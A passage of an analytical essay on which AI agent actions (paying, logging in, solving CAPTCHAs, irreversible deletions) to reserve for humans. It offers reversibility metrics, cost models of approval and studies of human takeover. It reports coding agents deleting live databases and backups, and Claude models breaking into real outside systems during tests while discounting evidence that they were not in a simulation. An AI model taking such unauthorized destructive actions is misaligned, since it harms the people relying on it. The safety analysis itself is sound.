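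None of the four grounds explains why an agent would hand a CAPTCHA back to the user. Solving one doesn't cost her money or commit her to anything. Websites use the puzzle to get evidence that a person is present, so it loses its purpose when software solves it. The user's approval doesn't help, since the evidence is for the website. Operator's rule, which left the puzzle to the user, fits this purpose better than OpenAI's current one. Approval would make sense if the aim were only to keep users informed.

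Bypassing a paywall is similar, because it harms the publisher more than the reader. Having the reader do it doesn't make it more legitimate, but it does make clear who did it, so legal responsibility is the closest fit of the four grounds. It also seems the most likely reason Google wants users to handle cookie banners themselves, since a wrong click there does little harm and is usually easy to reverse.

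A leaked password can't be made secret again, which is a good reason to keep it from the agent. That reason applies to typing the password, not to the login itself, and OpenAI's secure form separates the two. The form protects the password well but doesn't limit what the agent can do in the account afterwards. ChatGPT also keeps the user signed in for later tasks until the session expires, so typing the password once may give the agent access for a long time.

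OpenAI and Anthropic both recognize that a mistaken purchase can be costly, but OpenAI considers the user's approval sufficient, while Anthropic doesn't let Claude buy at all. Stock trades were once less contentious. OpenAI barred Operator from trading stocks because it judged the risk too great, and its usage rules also listed automated trading under regulated activity, which adds a legal reason. The need for physical touch explains none of the six placements, since all of them happen on a screen.

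### What shoppers want to keep

Surveys find that people welcome help from shopping agents until it is time to pay. Tarre (2026), in *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout*, reports that 63% of 1,000 Australian online shoppers were interested in trying an agent that helps them shop, but only 4% wanted AI assistance when they paid. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* similarly reports that some consumers are happy for an agent to fill the cart, but the vast majority of them are unwilling to let it pay.

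An Accenture survey covered by Chain Store Age is more useful for deciding which steps to hand back, because it separates choosing from paying. Of the respondents, 32% would let an agent make the final choice within limits they had set, provided they made the payment themselves. Only 9% would let an agent shop on its own and complete purchases. An approval step leaves the final choice to the user and the payment to the agent, so it may not reassure shoppers who want to pay themselves.

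Other evidence is more favorable to asking for approval. The payments company Ecommpay surveyed 1,750 people in the UK, France, Germany, Spain and Italy. Its *Agentic commerce and consumer trust* reports that the feature most likely to persuade people to use an agent, chosen by 37.1%, was knowing that it would ask before buying. Yet IT Brief's *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details* (2026) reports from the same research that only 13.9% wanted an agent to complete purchases even with their approval. These answers are consistent, because a person can want a safeguard on a product without wanting the product. Half the respondents would not trust an agent with their card details, and approving each purchase does little to remove that worry.

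These preferences have been stable in at least one country. In July 2026, Ipsos asked 2,000 Canadians the same questions it had asked in December 2024 (*AI can shop for you. But will consumers let it?*). The share who would let AI make the final purchase decision was 26%, essentially the same as before, although agents had improved a great deal. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain this well, since 44% had used AI for a shopping task in the previous six months.

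All these figures record what people say they would accept, and some come from companies that sell payment services. They don't show that shoppers make fewer mistakes when they complete the payment themselves. People's stated reasons are also only partly about mistakes. In Ecommpay's survey, slightly more respondents worried about losing control over decisions (34.7%) than about an agent buying the wrong thing (31.4%). Someone who wants control for its own sake has a reason to keep the payment step even if the agent never gets an order wrong.

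## Actions that cannot be undone

One of the two criteria OpenAI used to sort Operator's actions by risk was how easily someone could reverse a bad result. Whether lost money can be recovered, for example, depends on who tries to recover it, how soon they start, and what they accept as recovery, so irreversibility is a less objective reason to reserve a step for a human than it seems.

### What it takes to undo an action

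In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever took the action must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime.

An action that is not fully reversible is not always permanent. Sometimes a person can make up for it at a cost, as when a shop refunds an order minus a fee. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls such an action compensable: it has no exact inverse, but a further action can bring about an acceptable state. The paper counts an action as irreversible if compensation would be prohibitively expensive, so the same mistake can be irreversible for a small firm but compensable for a large one. Other effects can be reversed only before a deadline, or only by someone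 else, such as a bank or a system administrator. Several of these conditions can apply at once, as when a bank might return a mistaken payment only within a day, for a fee, and if the recipient agrees.

Sending an email is usually permanent in effect, because even if the sender can delete the message from the recipient's mailbox, she can't make the recipient forget what he has read. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery to outsiders in their most severe class. The "undo" button that some mail programs show for a few seconds works only because the program has not sent the message yet.

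A leaked password can't become secret again, but its owner can make it worthless by changing it. If she does so before anyone uses it, little harm follows, but she doesn't know how long she has.

A deleted file with a complete, reachable backup meets all three requirements at first. But if a colleague then starts a new file with the same name, restoring the backup over it destroys her work.

A contract with a fourteen-day cooling-off period becomes irreversible on the fifteenth day if the buyer does nothing. If an agent signs the contract and its user first reads about it three weeks later, it is too late for her to cancel.

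Even with written definitions, people classify actions differently. Waghmare and Sufi drew up a registry of 536 tools available to agents, each rated on a five-level scale. Sufi then rated a sample of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. The disagreements were partly about whether outsiders would see the change and who could carry out the recovery.

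### The probability of getting back

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, replaces these classes with a number. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define reversibility through the probability of returning to the earlier state within a set number of steps. If *s* is the state before the action *a*, one can write it as

$$R_k(s,a)=\max_{\pi}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{back in } s \text{ within } k \text{ steps} \mid s, a)$$

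where π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action. The maximum picks whichever policy is best at getting back. A value of 1 means that the agent can always return within *k* steps, and 0 means that it never can.

A designer who uses the formula has to be specific about several things that the word "irreversible" leaves vague. The limit *k* runs from the action, not from when somebody notices the mistake, so a high value doesn't guarantee that anyone will react in time. The formula covers only the agent's own policies, so it leaves out rescue by a bank or a hosting company, and it doesn't include cost. The designer also has to decide what belongs in the state. If it includes the mailbox but not what the recipient knows, deleting a sent email counts as a perfect return to the earlier state.

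*Revisable by Design* distinguishes an agent's own context, which software can always rewind to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world, which software can only partly reverse. For example, rewinding the agent's conversation to the moment before a payment does not reverse the payment.

The simplest way to estimate the probability that an action can be undone is to count. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) gives each action a deadline *k* steps later, scores it 1 if the agent gets back to the earlier state in time and 0 otherwise, and keeps a running average. This measures how often the agent returns rather than how often it could, so if the agent never tries to go back, harmless actions will be rated as irreversible. In a simple game with a cliff edge, the full method cut falls by more than 99.8%. Most of that reduction came from a second component that puts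 the agent back where it was after a bad move, which is possible in a game but not at a bank.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy to return everything to the starting position. Before the forward policy acts, the program checks the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover from that action. If the reward for resetting is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this estimate is the probability of a successful reset. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over.

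In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 meant that a person would have had to perform 78% fewer resets, without slowing learning. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method needed half as many of these resets as ordinary training to earn the same reward. However, the estimate is poor early in training because the reset policy has to learn from states it can't yet escape.

Grinsztajn and colleagues avoid training a second policy. Their program looks at pairs of moments from recorded behaviour and learns to predict which came first. The recordings already show the order, so nobody has to label them. In kitchen recordings, an egg is always whole before it is broken, but a door may be open before or after it is closed. Events that always occur in one order probably have an irreversible action between them.

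Habit can produce the same pattern. If an office agent always renames a file before moving it, the program may classify renaming as irreversible. Sorstkins and colleagues make this criticism, and add that a fixed time window misses actions that take longer to undo. The method also has trouble once nothing is moving. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) gives the example of an object that has fallen to the floor, out of a robot's reach. Each moment looks like the one before, so the order of events doesn't show whether the object is lost or resting safely.

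Another way to check whether an action can be undone is to save a simulator's exact state, try to get back to the start, and then reload the saved state. A failed search doesn't prove that no route exists, but this method is a much more direct test. It was used on robots learning without outside resets, in a simulated space with a trap whose pull was stronger than the robot's motors. With the trap at its largest, the robot using Leave no Trace was caught in nearly every run. With a weaker pull and no other change, it was never caught. A learned sense of what is reversible may therefore fail when a mistake cannot be undone, which is when it matters most.

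Some robots ask for help only after they have taken a step they cannot undo. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an agent that estimates whether its current state is irreversible and, if so, calls a person to repair the damage. This is useful in training, but the person steps in after the dangerous step instead of performing it for the agent.

### Labelling actions in advance

No simulator includes a supplier's bank or the person who reads an email, so designers of office agents usually label actions by whether they can be undone instead of simulating them. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling is never irreversible, so the agent does it without asking. Uploading a file is always irreversible,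 so the user must approve or reject it. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a separate language model decides whether the user must approve it.

This judge handles most of the difficult cases, because "click a button" can mean turning a page or paying a bill. The fixed labels are predictable and take little computation, but they are crude. For example, they can treat all file uploads alike, even though a user can easily remove a file from her private folder and a file on a public website may have been copied within minutes.

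Labels also don't account for what the agent did earlier. Visiting a web page is normally harmless, but an agent that has just read the firm's accounts could put figures from them into the page's address. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that, once the agent has read data, treats any action that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of a Claude agent, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. Their guard would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. It caught the other 11 because it treats web visits as possible leaks. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, their guard required approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times.

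Both guards have a human approve the step rather than perform it. Magentic-UI can hand some steps to the user, such as solving a CAPTCHA, but its instructions are to try everything else first. These hand-backs depend on what the agent can't do and have little to do with whether a step can be undone.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

OpenAI found that 8 of Operator's 13 errors were reversible within a few minutes. It described the other five as irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, which combines reversibility and severity in one category. Operator sent one email to the wrong recipient, which was permanent. Twice, it removed labels from many emails at once, which the user could repair if she had a record of which emails carried them. It also ordered the wrong dish, which the user could probably correct until the kitchen started cooking. Finally, it set a medication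 reminder for the wrong date, which took seconds to fix, but only until the patient missed a dose. At least two of the five errors would have been easy to reverse if somebody had noticed in time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from ordinary use appeared irreversible. A tool call is a single operation that an agent requests from other software. The company's Claude model classified each call in isolation, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several calls. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where saved versions make many mistakes easy to undo, and some calls may have been tests with no real effects.

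Even when few calls are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If a task takes 50 calls and the irreversible ones are spread evenly, about one task in three contains at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make the figure lower for most users and higher for some, such as those who run customer service. Giving these actions special treatment is still practical, because rare requests should cause less approval fatigue.

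### Two deleted databases

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions. According to his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, the agent ran a Terraform command that deleted the infrastructure behind a different project, his online course platform, including a database with years of course records. Fortune (2026) traced the error to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete.

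Under the definition above, neither Grigorev nor the agent could reverse the deletion, but AWS's support staff helped him get the data back. He wrote that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it both make the changes and execute them. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he took responsibility for the failure and argued that limiting what an agent can access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

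Jer Crane, who runs the car-rental software company PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 erased the company's live database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting company, Railway. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials and had found an access token that nobody at PocketOS had realised was so powerful. The Verge warns that some details come from the chatbot's own explanation, which may be wrong.

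TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane criticized the systems around the model because Railway required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the original data. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, though The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered.

In both cases, a deletion that would have been harmless in a test copy hit the live system. An agent that misidentifies the system it is working in will also misjudge what it can undo. Anthropic disclosed a more troubling version of this in 2026, when Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and the company's own assessment found that they discounted evidence that they were not. Restarting a simulation reverses everything done in it, so a guard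 that relies on the agent to judge whether an action is reversible will fail when the agent mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

### Why irreversibility does not pick out a human

A step that cannot be undone should be done by whoever or whatever is most reliable at it, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards and all the protection has to come before the action. This is a reason to hand the step to a person only if the person is more reliable than the agent. Irreversibility makes an error more serious, but it is not evidence about who is less likely to make one. Money sent to the wrong account is just as hard to recover when a bookkeeper mistypes the number as when an agent does. A surgical robot's cut is permanent too, which is a reason to want the steadier hand, whether it is the robot's or the surgeon's.

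One argument for having a person carry out these actions is that agents work so fast. Nobody at PocketOS could have intervened in nine seconds, whereas a person deleting things by hand can stop after the first unexpected result. But forcing the agent to pause would also slow it down.

People who want a human to perform these steps can also argue that a person has a better idea of what is real. Crane's team would probably have questioned a plan to delete a storage volume in order to fix a login problem. But the agent only needed to stop and state its plan for them to do that, and requiring approval also achieves this. Grigorev's case supports human performers less, because the confusion began when he set up his own laptop incorrectly, even though he teaches Terraform. If he had run the command himself, he might have noticed the problem, or he might have deleted the same database.

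*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits every later correction, so its downside includes everything that follows from it. This is a good reason to check assumptions before such an action and, where possible, to leave it until last, but it doesn't settle whether the agent or a human should take the action once the checks are done.

Handing every irreversible step back to a human doesn't prevent all permanent effects, because waiting can have them too. If the agent leaves a payment for the bookkeeper while she is on holiday, an early-payment discount may lapse. If a medication reminder isn't set until someone presses "save", it may come after the dose was due.

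Handing back does still remove the agent's access, and neither agent could have deleted a live database without credentials that reached it.

### Making the step reversible

Designers can often make a step reversible instead of handing it to a human. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that software save a copy of whatever an agent is about to overwrite, delete or reconfigure, so that any change within the system's own control can be undone. It recommends requiring human approval for sending emails, publishing messages and other actions with outside effects, which a saved copy cannot reverse.

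A backup helps only if it survives the action, as PocketOS discovered. Waghmare and Sufi also require the software to confirm that it has saved the earlier state before the agent proceeds. If the save fails, the action goes back to its more severe class.

Restoring a backup can destroy changes made after it was saved. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed it. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes. A method that merged the versions could undo only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. In a similar test, removing a table that the agent had added to a database also erased a row that someone had since entered. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the recovery could easily seem successful.

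Backups may not reduce the number of approvals much either. Waghmare and Sufi used the recorded runs to simulate backing up private files before an agent added to them. This removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests in ordinary runs. Most of the others were for actions that restoring a file would not undo.

Staging means letting the agent work on a copy that has no outside effect until someone releases it. A draft email, a test version of a website and a batch of unsent payments are all staged work. The agent can make and correct mistakes there, which leaves the release as the one short step that can't be undone. Staging makes it easier to reserve that step for a human, but a human still has to take it.

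With a delay, the action goes ahead unless someone objects. The invoice agent could schedule the £1,840 payment for the next morning, and the bookkeeper could cancel it until then. If she doesn't look, the payment goes out, so the delay protects her less than an approval request she has to answer. A delay suits mistakes that become obvious within hours, such as a duplicate payment that shows up in the day's list. Moving files to a trash folder that empties after thirty days gives the same kind of protection and uses little besides storage.

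These measures create new dangerous steps. Emptying the trash, deleting backups and cancelling a delay may look like routine housekeeping, but they make other mistakes permanent. Withholding the credentials for these steps from the agent would protect a great deal of work and cause very few interruptions.

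## The size of the loss and who is likelier to err

The size of a possible loss, like its permanence, is no evidence of whether a person or an AI agent is likelier to cause it. Yet size is the most intuitive reason to keep a step in human hands. If the printer's invoice were for £184,000 instead of £1,840, most bookkeepers would want to make the payment themselves. A firm that treats size as evidence of who is likelier to err can end up giving its largest payments to whoever gets them wrong more often.

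### The expected cost of each arrangement

An expected cost is the cost of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the agent gets a payment wrong, $p_H$ the probability that the bookkeeper gets it wrong when she makes it herself, and $L$ the loss from a wrong payment after any recovery. When she approves payments instead, she catches a share $d$ of the agent's errors. Approving costs $c_a$ of her time and performing costs $c_h$. The three arrangements then cost

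$$C_{\text{agent alone}} = p_A L$$

$$C_{\text{approval}} = p_A(1-d)L + c_a$$

$$C_{\text{performance}} = p_H L + c_h$$

Suppose the bookkeeper gets 0.5% of payments wrong, and that approving a payment takes £1 of her time and performing it takes £5. These figures and the agent's error rates in the table are invented. The table gives the expected cost of paying the printer £1,840, assuming a wrong payment loses the whole sum.

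| Agent's error rate | Share of errors the approver catches | Agent alone | Approval | Performance | Performance is cheapest above a loss of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | £36.80 | £8.36 | £14.20 | Never |
| 2% | 50% | £36.80 | £19.40 | £14.20 | £800 |
| 2% | 13.6% | £36.80 | £32.80 | £14.20 | £333 |
| 0.5% | 50% | £9.20 | £5.60 | £14.20 | Never |

Performance beats approval when

$$[\,p_A(1-d) - p_H\,]\,L > c_h - c_a$$

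The bracket is the difference between the errors an approver misses and the errors the bookkeeper makes herself. Multiplying this difference by the loss changes its size but not its sign.

If the agent errs on 2% of payments and the bookkeeper catches four in five of those errors when she reviews payments for approval, 0.4% of payments go wrong, compared with 0.5% when she makes them herself. Approval is then better whatever the size of the loss, and its advantage grows with the loss. If an error loses £1 million, having her perform the step costs on average about £1,000 more per payment than having her approve it.

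If the approver catches only half the errors, 1% of payments go wrong. Having the bookkeeper make the payment instead avoids one error in every 200 payments and costs £4 more each time, so it pays for itself once the loss from an error exceeds £800. But if a new version of the agent errs only 0.5% of the time, approval lets through errors in 0.25% of payments and is again the better choice, even though the invoice and the bookkeeper are the same.

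The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. If the firm's approvers are that inattentive, having them approve the agent's payments is never the cheapest arrangement. Below £333 the firm should let the agent pay without approval, and above £333 the bookkeeper should make the payment.

With these error rates, having a human approve the agent's work lets through as many errors as having the human do the work when the approver catches $1 - p_H/p_A$, or 75%, of the agent's mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers caught 45% of bad requests with an ordinary prompt and 76% with the clearest one. If those rates carried over to invoices, redesigning the approval screen would be enough to make approval the better choice.

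The formulas leave out the cost of refusing a legitimate payment. Volunteers with the clearest prompt refused 14% of legitimate requests. If sorting out each refusal took £10 worth of somebody's time, that would add about £1.37 to every approval, more than the approval itself costs.

They also treat the bookkeeper's error rate as independent of the agent's, which is true only if she does the whole job. If the agent fills in the form and she presses the button, she inherits whatever mistakes she fails to notice. Her error rate is then

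$$p_H = p_A(1-d') + s$$

where $d'$ is the share of the agent's mistakes that she notices while performing the step, and $s$ is the rate at which she adds mistakes of her own. Performance has the lower error rate only if $p_A(d'-d) > s$. In other words, pressing the button must make her notice enough extra mistakes to outweigh her own slips. With an agent that errs 2% of the time and slips of 0.1%, she has to notice five percentage points more of the agent's mistakes than she would as an approver. With an agent that errs 0.5% of the time, she has to notice 20 points more.

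### Where the averages mislead

Some mistakes are much harder to catch than others, and an average detection rate hides this. Suppose an agent gets 2% of payments wrong. Half of these errors are obvious, such as an extra zero, and a human approver catches 90% of them. The other half involve convincing forgeries, and she catches 10% of those. Overall she catches half the errors, so 1% of payments go wrong. If a better agent stops making the obvious errors, its error rate halves to 1%, but 0.9% of payments still go wrong, because the approver was already catching nearly all the errors that disappeared.

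Handing the payment back to her doesn't help much. If she falls for nine forgeries in ten as an approver, she'll probably fall for most of them when she types the account number herself. A second check reduces errors only to the extent that the second checker makes different mistakes from the first. For forged invoices, a phone call to the printer works better than having her either approve the payment or make it herself.

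Errors can also be correlated between firms. Suppose 1,000 firms each pay an invoice of £1,840, and each payment has a 2% chance of going wrong. The expected total loss is £36,800 whether bookkeepers or AI agents make the payments. If 1,000 bookkeepers make unrelated mistakes, the number of wrong payments will usually be between about 11 and 29. If every firm runs the same agent and a single flaw causes all its errors, there is a 2% chance of losing £1.84 million in one day. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, raised a similar concern about medical AI in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, saying that an unsupervised system could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale. A single firm can ignore this correlation, but a bank or insurer that serves many of the firms has to account for it.

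A firm may also leave out losses that fall on others. If the agent emails customers' records to the wrong person, the customers bear most of the harm. A firm that bears a quarter of the loss will treat the loss as a quarter of its real size, so in the £800 example it would keep using approval until the total loss passed £3,200. This justifies using regulation or a contract to make the firm count the whole loss. It isn't in itself a reason to have a human perform the step, because a larger loss $L$ only multiplies the difference in error rates.

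Some losses are too large to offset with later savings. If a firm loses its entire £20,000 bank balance on one payment, it won't survive to save £4 on each of the next thousand. When that much is at risk, the firm should mostly ignore the cost of the bookkeeper's time and choose the arrangement with the lowest error rate, whichever that is. It can also reduce the possible loss, for instance by sending £1 first and asking the supplier to confirm that it arrived.

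Error rates are hard to know, and this seems to me the best argument for caution about using agents where a mistake would be ruinous.

A bookkeeper who gets five of 1,000 payments wrong has an observed error rate of 0.5%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. Measuring rarer errors takes far more data. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 payments, a tester needs about 30,000 payments in a row without a failure, and may have to start again when the vendor changes the model. People have had longer to build a record at most jobs, though few small firms have ever counted their bookkeeper's mistakes.

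### Taking over partway

The bookkeeper's 0.5% error rate applies when she opens the invoice, compares it with the order and fills in the form herself. If an agent hands her a completed form, she has done none of this, and her error rate may be quite different. At 1.2%, she would do worse than an approver who catches only half of the agent's errors.

The human's error rate therefore depends on how ready she is. Researchers have studied this readiness most closely in cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over.

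Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Most drivers respond quickly but some take far longer, so a car that allows only the average time gives slower drivers too little.

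Drivers can get their hands back on the wheel before they are ready to drive. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers who had been doing nothing else took hold of the wheel in about 1.3 seconds but needed about 4.2 seconds to bring the car back to a safe position. Drivers occupied with something such as a video or the news took 1.9 to 2.6 seconds to reach the wheel and at least half a second longer to reach a safe position. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, and another study in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds.

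Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers more warning time than they need improves takeovers up to a point. Beyond that, takeovers get worse, partly because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. Studies have recommended anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds of warning, but in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles asked the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane.

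The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h on roads with a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. According to the United Nations treaty record, it took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties. When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop safely. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began before doing so, unless the car or its driving system has failed severely. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds.

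The car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, but not every driver will necessarily be ready by then. The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver throughout, and to treat her as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown within the last 30 seconds that she is available. When the car demands that she take over, it turns off films and other entertainment on its own screens. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must make the demand early enough that it can still stop before the event if she doesn't respond.

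Software agents can copy much of this. An agent can check that the bookkeeper is at her desk before handing her a payment, leave everything in a safe state while it waits, and have a plan in case she doesn't respond. Time is usually less of a problem than on a motorway, because a payment can wait an hour without harm. Information is more of a problem, because a bookkeeper looking at a finished form can't see whether the agent matched the invoice to the right order, whereas a driver can look up and see the road.

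The agent can show her the invoice and the order beside the form, but reading them takes time. If this raises the cost of performing the step from £5 to £10, performing it is better than approving it only for losses above £1,800, up from £800. The printer's £1,840 is just above that threshold. If she reads neither document, the cost stays low, but her error rate moves towards the agent's.

### Skills that fade

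Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. One of these is taking over when the automation fails. But manual skill deteriorates without use, so a once-skilled operator who has spent years watching a screen may no longer be good at running the process by hand. She also takes over after something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual.

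Bainbridge also pointed out that operators need recent knowledge of the process as well as general skill. Operators at some plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting these growths in late 2021. After that, whether doctors used the software depended on the date of the colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months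 before its introduction with those also done without it in the three months after. The nineteen doctors who took part had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

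There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused all of this. Nobody assigned doctors or patients to the two periods at random. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggested that the extra workload could explain the decline. He also doubted that doctors with about 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might simply have changed their habits. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

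The researchers called their work hypothesis-generating in a reply printed alongside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill this way.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, neither group's rate in the last phase differed significantly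 from its rate in the first. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate.

The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when Pedersen and colleagues tested them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the AI is gone. Someone who receives hand-backs is in the Polish doctors' position, since they will use the agent again for the next invoice. If regular use of an agent makes people less vigilant between uses, hand-backs reach them while their vigilance is reduced, even if they would recover within weeks of giving up the agent.

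This also makes $p_H$ harder to measure. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the software on, which looks like an improvement on the 22.4% they found with it off but is below the 28.4% they found before it arrived. A firm that measures its bookkeeper's error rate after a year with an agent may likewise underestimate how well she could do the job.

### Whether practice keeps the skill

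Reserving some steps for people might solve this problem, because a person who regularly performs part of the job stays able to do it. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling work or simulation with the AI turned off, and recording doctors' performance with and without it separately.

The Polish study gives this reply little support. Its doctors performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, far more practice than any reserved step would give a bookkeeper, and their detection rate still fell. Either they lost skill despite regular practice, or workload or chance caused the drop and the study gives no reason to worry about lost skill. Deliberate practice with feedback might preserve skill better than ordinary work without the software, but neither study tested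 this.

Practice also maintains only the skills a person uses. A bookkeeper who only presses "pay" each week doesn't practise spotting forged invoices. If the firm wants her to be able to spot them when the agent is down, she has to keep checking invoices herself. Checking is a different phase of the task from payment, and it may not include any step reserved for a human.

People can also practise where a mistake would cost less. If the agent errs 0.5% of the time and an approver catches half its errors, having the bookkeeper make the printer's payment herself costs £8.60 more than approval: £4 in extra time and £4.60 in extra expected losses. On a £100 invoice, the extra cost is £4.25. Doing one small invoice a week this way comes to about £220 a year, a reasonable price for a firm that must keep paying suppliers through an outage. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science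 Media Centre, says cyber-attacks and compromised IT systems might suddenly make medical AI unavailable. The need to keep skills alive therefore justifies having people do some of the work, but it is a poor basis for choosing which steps they keep permanently.

### When the agent gets better

An assignment based on error rates can quickly become outdated as agents improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this progress by time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task an agent should complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a human expert would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put it at around 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues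 (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's plot had shown a doubling every four months before the update, and the update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

A time horizon isn't an error rate for a single step, but a simple assumption connects them. If an agent with horizon $h$ is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its chance of failing a task of length $t$ is

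$$1 - 2^{-t/h}$$

For a five-minute task, this gives an error rate of about 3.1% if the agent's horizon is 110 minutes, and 0.2% once that horizon has doubled four times. At 3.1%, with an approver who catches half the agent's errors, the bookkeeper should perform the step herself if the loss from an error exceeds about £380. At 0.2%, the agent makes fewer errors than she does, even without an approver.

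Under the same assumption, an agent's error rate halves each time its horizon doubles. If the horizon doubles every four months, an agent that errs 2% of the time now will err 1% of the time in four months. An approver who catches half of its errors would then let through no more than the bookkeeper makes. After eight months, the agent alone would match her. A firm that reserved payments over £800 for a person in January might have no reason to by autumn.

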